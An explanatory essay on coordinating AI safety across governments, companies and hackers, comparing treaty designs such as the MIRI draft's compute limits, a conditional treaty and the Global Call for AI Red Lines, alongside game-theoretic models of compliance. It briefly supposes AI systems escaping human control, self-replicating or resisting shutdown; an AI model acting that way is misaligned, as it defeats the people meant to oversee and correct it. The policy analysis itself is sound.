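# Coordinating AI safety measures across governments, technology companies and independent hackers

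## The actors and what a common solution must do

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system escapes its makers' control. Most of its methods apply to one system at a time. Engineers train a model to follow its users' intentions, test it for dangerous abilities, or confine it to isolated computers. These methods don't protect anyone from a system that someone else builds without such care. Governments, companies and private individuals all build or alter AI. Their interests and the laws they are subject to often conflict, so a measure meant to protect everyone has to bind or persuade all three groups.

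Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a measure local if it affects only one AI and global if it ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They have in mind future systems that equal or surpass human intelligence. A local measure can become global if something carries it to every other builder, such as an international agreement. They sort the global proposals into four groups:

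- No AI: a ban, or some other obstacle, stops anyone from building advanced AI.
- One AI: the first superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, prevents the creation of others.
- Many AIs: a network of systems watches its own members and can jointly overpower any that goes rogue.
- Humans inside AI: people become part of the system, for example through brain implants or as simulated minds.

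Whether a proposal needs consent depends as much on how it is carried out as on what kind of proposal it is. A ban on AI could come through a treaty, which needs the consent of the states that sign it, or through bombing the world's chip factories, which would impose the ban on people who never agreed to it. Turchin and colleagues think that even a treaty ban would need an agency empowered to use force, in effect a world government for AI, and they see little chance of one unless a spectacular accident comes first. One country could use a single dominant AI to seize power without anyone's agreement, but merely intending to build it could provoke a rival into a nuclear strike. An international project could instead build a single guardian system by consent, though that too probably requires a world government first. A network of AIs starts with agreement among the teams that share their results,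 but it would then police outsiders too. Merging with machines requires consent only from those who merge, but everyone else would still live under whatever system prevents a more powerful, wholly artificial AI from appearing.

So every route leaves some people who have to be stopped whether they agree or not, and it matters a good deal who they are and how many there are.

### Governments, companies and independent hackers

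Governments want security and economic growth, and a few want to lead in AI. They can block a common measure by refusing to ratify it, by shielding their own companies from it, or by signing it and secretly breaking it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) separates the few states whose developers build the most advanced AI from the many that mainly adopt it. A few governments can therefore decide most of what happens to AI safety, while poorer countries have reason to fear rules that hold back their development. The paper also uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", meaning actors who gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. A great power might therefore enforce safety standards out of self-interest, although great powers acting separately could also speed up the race between them.

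Governments respond mostly to other governments, which can reciprocate restraint, grant or withhold access to trade and technology, and stop trusting a state that breaks its word. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats reputation as the main reason for a great power to comply with an agreement when no other state can physically halt its programme. Reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI continue to profit from trade with each other, which is uncertain.

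Companies want revenue and a lead over their competitors. The most important here are the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time. A company bears the full cost of its own safety work while the benefit spreads to everyone, so Blomquist and colleagues expect the market to supply too little of it. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry by causing an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Each company therefore has a reason to want the others bound by safety rules, even if it would prefer an exemption for itself. Companies can obstruct a measure by lobbying against it, withholding the technical information it depends on, or releasing a model before the rules take effect. They are also the easiest of the three actors to reach,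 since they have addresses, bank accounts, insurers and customers.

Independent hackers are skilled individuals and small groups outside governments and large firms, and their aims conflict. Security researchers look for flaws and mostly want them repaired, but they also want credit, pay and protection from lawsuits. They have power because they can choose whether to report a flaw privately or publish it at once. Open-source developers want to study, change and share software. They can alter the safeguards of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and share the result, and nobody can recall the copies. Criminals want to make money or cause damage, and they can steal models that are not available to download. Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA's *Key issues*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, traces the spread of dangerous capabilities to these same channels: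 a culture of open publication, the general openness of AI research, and theft.

A measure that works with one kind of hacker can fail with another. Legal protection and rewards for reporting flaws would win over many security researchers but not thieves. A law against tampering with a model's safeguards might stop honest researchers from testing them, while criminals would ignore it. Restricting the publication of powerful models would deprive criminals of free tools, but open-source developers would also lose something they value and get little in return.

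### Four tests for any proposal

An arrangement among governments, companies and independent hackers has to give each of them enough reason to join, make cheating detectable, cover everyone building dangerous AI, and keep working when governments and technology change.

The participation constraint means that an actor joins only if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside. No court can compel a sovereign state to sign, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that powerful states will join only if membership serves their security and economic interests. Environmental economists call an agreement stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Their results are discouraging because typically only two or three countries join without additional incentives, a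 finding that *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces to papers from 1993 and 1994.

For AI, the calculation also includes the danger of the race itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a treaty can be worth joining even for a state with an 80% chance of winning. In a simplified version of the calculation, joint restraint is worth 1 to the leading state, victory is worth W, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. If the race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × W, or 0.4W, so the state should join unless it values victory at more than 2.5 times joint restraint. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, that threshold drops to about 1.4. Two governments with identical interests could therefore reach opposite decisions because they estimate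 the risk differently. If the leading state expects to gain more by racing, the trailing state can offer concessions to make up some of the difference. For many criminals, no acceptable terms exist, so an arrangement can only deny them the means to do harm.

Detection matters because a party that expects others to cheat has little reason to comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Each country has to monitor the other closely enough that secret progress would not be worthwhile, and cooperation can last if the burden of monitoring does not outweigh the value of the pause for either country. That burden is therefore part of the participation constraint, and it can include disclosing secrets as well as spending money. Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA gives the example of a ban on AI systems that can launch cyberattacks on their own.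 Inspectors might need source code, training data and testing environments, all of which governments and companies treat as secrets.

The number of developers a common solution must reach depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues estimated that there were very roughly 100 AI teams, with about ten major companies doing most of the research. They noted that one database listed 957 AI companies and that many individual researchers and university projects appeared on no list. Most of these developers could not have caused a catastrophe even if they had tried, so their total matters less than the number who could. That number rises when computing gets cheaper or when someone publishes or steals a powerful model.

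Finally, a common solution must last through changes of government, because safety cooperation takes years or decades and elections come sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites US President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. President Trump later rescinded the order.

Growing computing power can make an agreement unsustainable even if every government has kept to it. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both sides keep accumulating chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could close the same gap in 5.74 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. Voluntary cooperation in the example stops being sustainable after month 18.9. The exact month deserves little weight because it depends on assumed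 payoffs and an invented scenario. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, since it requires only that computing power keeps growing while the rules stay the same.

A country outside the agreement might also catch up. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. This makes joining safer, but every member must then plan for the others' departure. The clause therefore helps with the first test but makes the fourth somewhat harder to pass.

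### The arithmetic of unanimity

If five governments and ten companies each accept an agreement with probability 0.95, independently of one another, the chance that all fifteen accept is 0.95^15, or about 0.46. Adding a hundred independent groups, for 115 parties in all, lowers that chance to about 0.003. For an even chance that all 115 accept, each would have to be about 99.4% likely to do so.

Real decisions are not independent, and this can help. If the ten companies obey their governments, only five decisions remain and the chance rises to 0.77. Treaties can deliberately link decisions. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, describes how the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did this. After enough countries had joined, those that stayed out or broke the rules faced trade restrictions, so every new signature made staying out more expensive.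 In an assurance game, where each side prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it trusts the others to do so, one major power's acceptance may lead another to accept. But a single refusal or change of government can also cause several parties to drop out together. The figure of 0.003 is best read as a reason to avoid designs that give everyone a veto.

The same multiplication applies to harmful acts. If each of 115 parties has a 5% chance of taking some dangerous step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 99.7%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen without selfishness or malice. In their model, N people each estimate an action's value to the world, with some random error, and act if their estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the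 action is actually harmful and each person has probability p of misjudging it, someone acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an action whose true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, p is about 16%, and with only four people the chance that someone acts is about one half. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and they include the reverse case, in which the most pessimistic party blocks a worthwhile treaty that all must ratify.

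One of their cases closely resembles the problem of AI. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should defer to the group, for instance by following existing law or a majority vote among those able to act. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could agree on guidelines. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. One objection is that deference could stop whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among his colleagues on leaking the Pentagon Papers, and a forum reply,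 *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes its title from the view that independent action usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may have been true historically. The objection is strongest for disclosures and criticism, and weaker for releases that cannot be undone and could harm people everywhere. Deference also does nothing to stop criminals, who aren't trying to judge what serves the common good.

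### Weakest links, total effort and best shots

Whether a public good requires everyone to take part depends on how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three cases, in which the result depends on the sum of the contributions, the smallest contribution, or the largest. Slowing climate change depends on the sum, so Monaco's absence hardly matters. Defence against an asteroid depends on the largest contribution, since one country with a good missile can protect everybody. Eradicating polio depends on the smallest, which makes it a weakest-link problem, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor.

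AI safety includes all three kinds of problem. If one team discovered a reliable way to control advanced AI and shared it, the whole world could benefit. Repairing the software that AI-assisted attackers might exploit depends largely on total effort. Preventing the first catastrophic system is a weakest-link problem among those able to build one.

Hirshleifer expected people to shirk least in weakest-link problems, because the smallest contribution sets the total and no one can rely on the others' efforts. Harrison and Hirshleifer report strong experimental support for this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Barrett is less hopeful in *Global Disease Eradication*. A disease dies out in a country once the vaccinated share of its people reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one case infects in a population without immunity.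 For polio, with an R₀ of about 6, that share is 83%. The disease disappears from the world only when the least vaccinated country reaches this threshold. But as other countries succeed, fewer infections enter the last country, so it has less reason to finish vaccinating. It may stop short even when eradication would benefit the world enormously.

Smallpox eradication narrowly succeeded. The World Health Organization approved the program's initial budget by a margin of two votes, and for the first seven years cash donations from all sources came to less than $200,000 a year. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefits at more than 400 times the costs. He adds that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on help from others. A small AI laboratory that cannot protect its models from thieves would be a similar weak link, and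 threatening it with sanctions would not make its computers more secure.

Hirshleifer's optimism applies only partly to AI. A country that neglects vaccination saves only the cost of the vaccine, whereas a developer that ignores a pause might gain a lead over everyone who observed it. The restraint of others can therefore increase the reward for defecting.

The size of that reward depends partly on engineering. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that technical progress and coordination can each make up for weakness in the other. If safe AI did every task as cheaply and well as unsafe AI, hardly anyone would need persuading to use it. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society can handle a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems, but that it probably cannot handle a tenfold one. A tenfold advantage in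 productivity could compound, multiplying the relative influence of those who use unsafe systems by 30 to 1,000 times in a decade, so even a few defectors would soon matter. Informal norms among researchers might be enough for a small gap, but a large one would require tight international controls that Christiano doubts will work. On this view, raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of the best available is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%.

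These are one researcher's judgements. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety research also advances capabilities, so a state that shares the better methods may strengthen a rival. Christiano defines a safe system as one that applies its efforts as its users would want. Such a system removes much of the temptation for a company or a government to cut corners, but it would also do what a criminal wanted.

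## The case for a binding world treaty

If one developer could build a system that endangers everyone, voluntary restraint protects people only until the first capable developer refuses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

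A treaty binds companies and individuals through national law. In 1998, after the United States had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act that bound American firms to its terms. The firms could lobby against the act, but they had no right of their own to refuse.

Some of the companies now ask for rules that would bind their rivals too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI has called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,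 OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). But their employers' requests stop short of a ban. In December 2026 OpenAI wanted limits on how powerful superintelligence can become, while Anthropic wanted developers to pace their work with safety measures, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

National politicians can go further, but only within their own countries. Maura Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Even if Congress passed it, developers in other countries could keep working on the technology.

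### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would stop anyone from creating superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits compute, the computing work that goes into training. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

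- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the training run in advance, open its code and data to supervised review, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Models that already exist may not receive more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

The upper limit is below even the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so repeating that run would be illegal under the treaty.

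Governments would also have 120 days to find and register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit unnoticed but would struggle to reach the upper one.

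Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the small cluster could train it in a week. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on decentralised training and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. The researchers estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

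By signing the treaty, the United States would give up its technological lead and China would give up the chance to overtake it. Both would have to admit foreign inspectors. In return, each would get the other's restraint and a veto over the agreement's main decisions. Smaller countries have a more practical reason to join, since only members could buy and use AI chips, subject to supervision.

A frontier developer would have to give up its next model, as would its competitors, but it could keep its data centres and go on selling its existing models. Someone with a gaming computer would notice little. Some AI researchers might lose their careers, and the draft treaty cites a precedent for helping them, a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Member countries would also offer asylum to people who report violations and to their families.

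All of this assumes that no existing model can automate much of AI research. If one can, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control what people do with existing models. The MIRI researchers give this as a reason to act early.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a less drastic treaty in TIME in late 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Until then, most development could continue.

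*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out how such a treaty would work. Government AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and revise it as algorithms improve. Public evaluators would test any model above the threshold at intervals during training, while accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that development stops. The rules would ideally cover military projects too.

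The treaty text sets no fixed compute threshold. The other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Leaving the threshold open makes a treaty easier to sign, but it postpones the argument over the number until the institutes have to choose it.

The danger point is even vaguer. The TIME article suggests, as an example, allowing a general-purpose model if its developer can show that the risk of losing control of it is below 0.002% a year. That is one failure in 50,000 years, and no available test can show that a model's risk is that low. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. An institute would therefore have to reject almost every powerful model or approve some on far weaker evidence than the limit requires.

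A government that doubts the danger would still have a reason to sign, because it gives up little unless the danger appears. It would have to fund competent evaluators and let them stop a national champion's development. A company would have to open its models to the evaluators, but it could keep developing as long as it passed their tests, and foreign rivals would face the same tests. Cloud providers would identify their customers and report heavy computing use. Individuals who use ordinary AI products, or build small ones, could continue almost as they do now.

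The MIRI researchers object to waiting because dangerous abilities may appear without warning and AI chips will spread to more places in the meantime. The choice between the two designs depends largely on whether tests can detect danger before it is too late to stop. If they can, the MIRI draft gives up years of progress unnecessarily, but if they can't, the conditional treaty may take effect after someone has already trained the dangerous model.

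### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is an appeal for a treaty. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 Nobel or Turing prize winners and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that nobody may allow, and on a way to enforce them.

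The campaign offers examples without endorsing any of them. Some would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would prohibit building an AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, or one that people cannot immediately shut down. None of the examples sets a compute limit, and negotiators would have to decide what counts as a "significant" improvement.

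Governments would write the prohibitions into law, license advanced systems and accept checks by an international technical body. The campaigners expect rivals to agree because red lines are the minimum that everyone can accept. They cite the 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans should control nuclear weapons. They also cite UNESCO's recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, which all 193 members adopted, but some of those governments still use AI this way.

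Leading companies have published their own dangerous-capability thresholds. A treaty would turn these into common rules, so that a competitor couldn't gain by setting a looser threshold or moving to a more permissive country. Red lines on use would also bind individuals more directly than the other two designs do. A person could cross one at home with an open-weight model, using far less computing power than any compute threshold. Most people don't want to generate child abuse imagery or attack a power grid, so these rules wouldn't burden them, but the police would still have to deal with those who do.

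Three months before the deadline, campaigners were still pressing governments to act. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with the Global Call's two managing organisations, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. Such self-improvement would make the MIRI draft's limits on training inadequate.

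### Would a state that understood the danger cheat?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives the strongest reason to expect compliance. They argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so whoever builds one first will die along with everyone else. A government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating, and fear for its own survival would lead it to help stop others. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, suggests that people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of death.

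A state deciding whether to cheat on a treaty faces the same trade-off as one deciding whether to join. If joint restraint is again worth 1 and victory is worth W, a state that expects to win and puts the probability of extinction at p gains by cheating when (1 − p)W is greater than 1. It would have to value victory more than 100 times as highly as joint restraint if p is 99%, but only more than about 1.05 times as highly if p is 5%.

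Many people who take the danger seriously are much closer to the second figure. The MIRI researchers cite a 10–25% estimate of civilisation-scale catastrophe from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At 25%, the threshold is still only 1.33, so even a leader who fully believed Amodei's warning might cheat. The MIRI researchers reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since other industries must prevent accidents that are far less likely and far less deadly. That public safety standard is hard to dispute, but governments have let AI companies continue while the companies' own executives cite odds like these.

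Enforcement therefore has to deter states that aren't convinced of the danger. If other countries would stop a secret project with probability q and leave the cheater with nothing, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − q)(1 − p)W is greater than 1. With p still at 5%, a 90% chance of being stopped raises the threshold for W from 1.05 to about 10.5. The book's website accepts this point and proposes that a coalition of major powers threaten any government that doesn't share their fear.

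The book's nuclear example is less persuasive. It notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons illegally but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to be destroyed. But the book also argues that building superintelligence would itself kill everyone, so a treaty would have to stop anyone from building it, and international law didn't stop North Korea from building the bomb. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

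According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the book also makes a far fuller case for the danger than for its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must enact one now.

### The Baruch Plan and nuclear non-proliferation

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to surrender its veto. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to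 none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

An AI treaty faces the same dispute over who must give something up first, and the same reluctance to admit foreign inspectors. But in 1946 the United States already had the atomic bomb and would have kept the knowledge of how to build it. Under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China would have a superintelligence to surrender, and both would stop large training runs at the same time. The draft also lets them keep the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

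The failure of 1946 counts against the view that understanding the danger would be enough. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a bomb gives its owner power, whereas a superintelligence would not obey its owner, but this would persuade only governments that already accept their central claim.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is less ambitious than the MIRI draft. It let five states keep nuclear weapons while they pursued disarmament, and offered the others peaceful nuclear technology if they renounced weapons and accepted inspections. The MIRI draft makes a similar offer, with supervised AI chips in place of supervised reactors. Both technologies also depend on equipment that few suppliers can make. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of a machine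 needed to produce them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and it probably kept the number of nuclear powers well below what it would otherwise have been. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. Four failures among roughly 195 countries is a success rate of about 98%. That is a considerable achievement for nuclear weapons, but a single failure would defeat the purpose of a treaty against superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also obliges members to help prevent development outside the treaty, or at least not to obstruct others' efforts to prevent it. AI is also harder to contain because a stolen model can be copied in minutes, while every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

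The Global Call also cites the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller states created without the largest military powers. That approach suits landmines better than frontier AI, because the countries most likely to stay out are where the leading developers work.

### Outsiders, power and lost benefits

A treaty cannot legally bind a country that never signed it. Under the MIRI draft, members would refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to non-member countries, and would impose sanctions on any that still tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The attacking member would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat had ended and annex no territory.

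The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not obviously one. The target would also never have agreed to tolerate a strike. Proponents reply that states already use force to prevent proliferation, as Israel and the United States did against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that a clear warning makes force less likely to be needed. This is plausible against a weak country that depends on imported chips, but much less so against one with nuclear weapons.

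The same difficulty exists inside the agreement. A special inspection of a suspected site requires both the United States and China to consent, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and, in the end, on threatening another nuclear power.

The MIRI draft tries to avoid the world government for AI that Turchin and colleagues thought such a ban would need. Its technical body has no army, data centres can remain in private hands, and national governments do most of the policing. MIRI admits that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argues that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one to smaller countries. Their worry is rule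 by two governments, since the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves and everyone else could only make recommendations.

The remaining objection is that a treaty would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. The MIRI researchers accept that their plan would forgo useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They answer that people could still use existing models, and that work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue, with exemptions from the training limits where necessary. The conditional treaty would preserve more of the benefits because it also allows new general-purpose models that pass its tests.

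How much this matters depends on the length of the halt. The MIRI researchers say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence. They therefore propose preparing for a halt of decades that leaders could end early. A halt that long would harm patients waiting for treatments that only a more capable general model could discover, and poor countries hoping to use such models to catch up. The researchers also concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept the full agreement. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the more burdensome restrictions as political support grows.

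## The case for starting with the United States and China

No global limit on AI can work without the United States and China, and few other countries could soon undermine one. Even the MIRI draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies on a coalition led by these two countries. A more modest plan is for the two governments to reach an agreement first and bring in everyone else later.

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say the United States and China make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind. The two countries also have most of the hardware. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their worldwide dataset and China had 15%.

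Two parties can also settle terms more easily than many. If each party accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, the probability that all accept is 0.90 for two parties and 0.46 for fifteen. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. If one of the two cheats, the other knows who did it.

Larger agreements have started with two countries. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which other countries then helped to revise. In November 2014 the American and Chinese presidents jointly announced climate targets, and the Paris Agreement followed thirteen months later. The United States has since left that agreement twice, so a bilateral start doesn't guarantee that a global deal will last.

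The United States and China could use access to their chips, models and markets to draw in other countries. If only one of them attaches safety conditions to its technology, a third country can buy from the other, but if both attach the same conditions, it has no other source for the most advanced systems. Countries do join groups that offer technology. For example, Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, grew from 7 signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). But Pax Silica offers its members investment and commercial cooperation, so its growth is little evidence of whether they would accept limits on their own AI.

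None of this explains why the two rivals would hold back. To get them to do so, some supporters would negotiate a slowdown now, others would build an American lead first and bargain from it, and others would rely on threats.

### A joint slowdown

In a negotiated slowdown, each government would restrain its own developers only if the other did the same. Neither would have to trust the other's intentions if it could verify the other's restraint. The two could limit the size of training runs, as the MIRI draft does, or the electrical power of new data centres.

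Power is easier to observe than training. A gigawatt data centre needs substations, transmission lines and large cooling systems, which satellites can photograph, and inspectors can measure its electricity supply without reading any code. A power cap limits how fast a country can expand its computing, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a particular dangerous model. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so one gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them. At half their peak speed, they would pass the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour.

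Better algorithms would also offset much of the cap's effect. Suppose a country has 20 gigawatts of AI data centres and would otherwise add 10 in the next year. Capping additions at 2 gigawatts would cut the growth in power from 50% to 10%. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls by a factor of three, as in the estimate that the MIRI researchers cite, the country's effective computing power still grows 3.3-fold, compared with 4.5-fold without the cap. The cap might slow growth more than this because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, or less because developers can replace old chips with more efficient ones without using more electricity.

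The two governments would probably disagree about what counts as an equal limit. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but has less advanced chips. If American chips did twice as much work per watt, equal power caps would give the United States twice as much new computing capacity. China could ask for a higher cap or better chips, but Washington would see either as helping China catch up. A cap on new capacity would also favour the country with more existing data centres, since it would not limit those.

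A slowdown could fail even if both sides complied with it, because the follower might use the time to close the gap, as in Gan's model, and the leader might then withdraw. It could also fail if one side doubts that the other will hold back, a danger in any assurance game.

### An allied lead as a bargaining tool

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China but keep its advantage. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain and deny its adversaries advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. As its strongest opponents became more isolated, they might eventually accept the same offer.

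Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 called for a slowdown on safety grounds. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he wrote that pacing the technology worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also that the United States should keep its restrictions on chip sales and slow China's progress.

These two aims conflict less than they seem to. A developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind until the lead runs out. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, measured by work at full speed. If it slows to half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 12 months. If export controls also slow China to three-quarters speed, catching up takes 24 months. The leader gains time for safety work without waiting for a treaty, and the follower has more reason to negotiate because the controls keep it behind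 for longer. If the United States stopped completely, however, the same controls would only increase the time China needs to catch up from six months to eight.

Beijing rejected the essay within days. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook". These replies were partly propaganda, but the underlying objection is reasonable. A country that agrees to a slowdown while export controls hold it back may be agreeing to stay behind. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Amodei has written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, which makes it hard for Chinese officials to believe the controls are temporary.

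Export controls give the United States bargaining power only if China wants the chips and Washington is willing to sell them in exchange for concessions. Both conditions are in doubt. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese customers had ordered few of them while the country built its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his view that this industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still slow China down, but an offer of H200s won't win many concessions. An offer of better chips might, but that same week the US government tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

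Chinese companies may also be able to catch up without the chips. On 8 September three American agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, each new American model helps its Chinese competitors, and the American lead shrinks faster than one would expect from counting chips.

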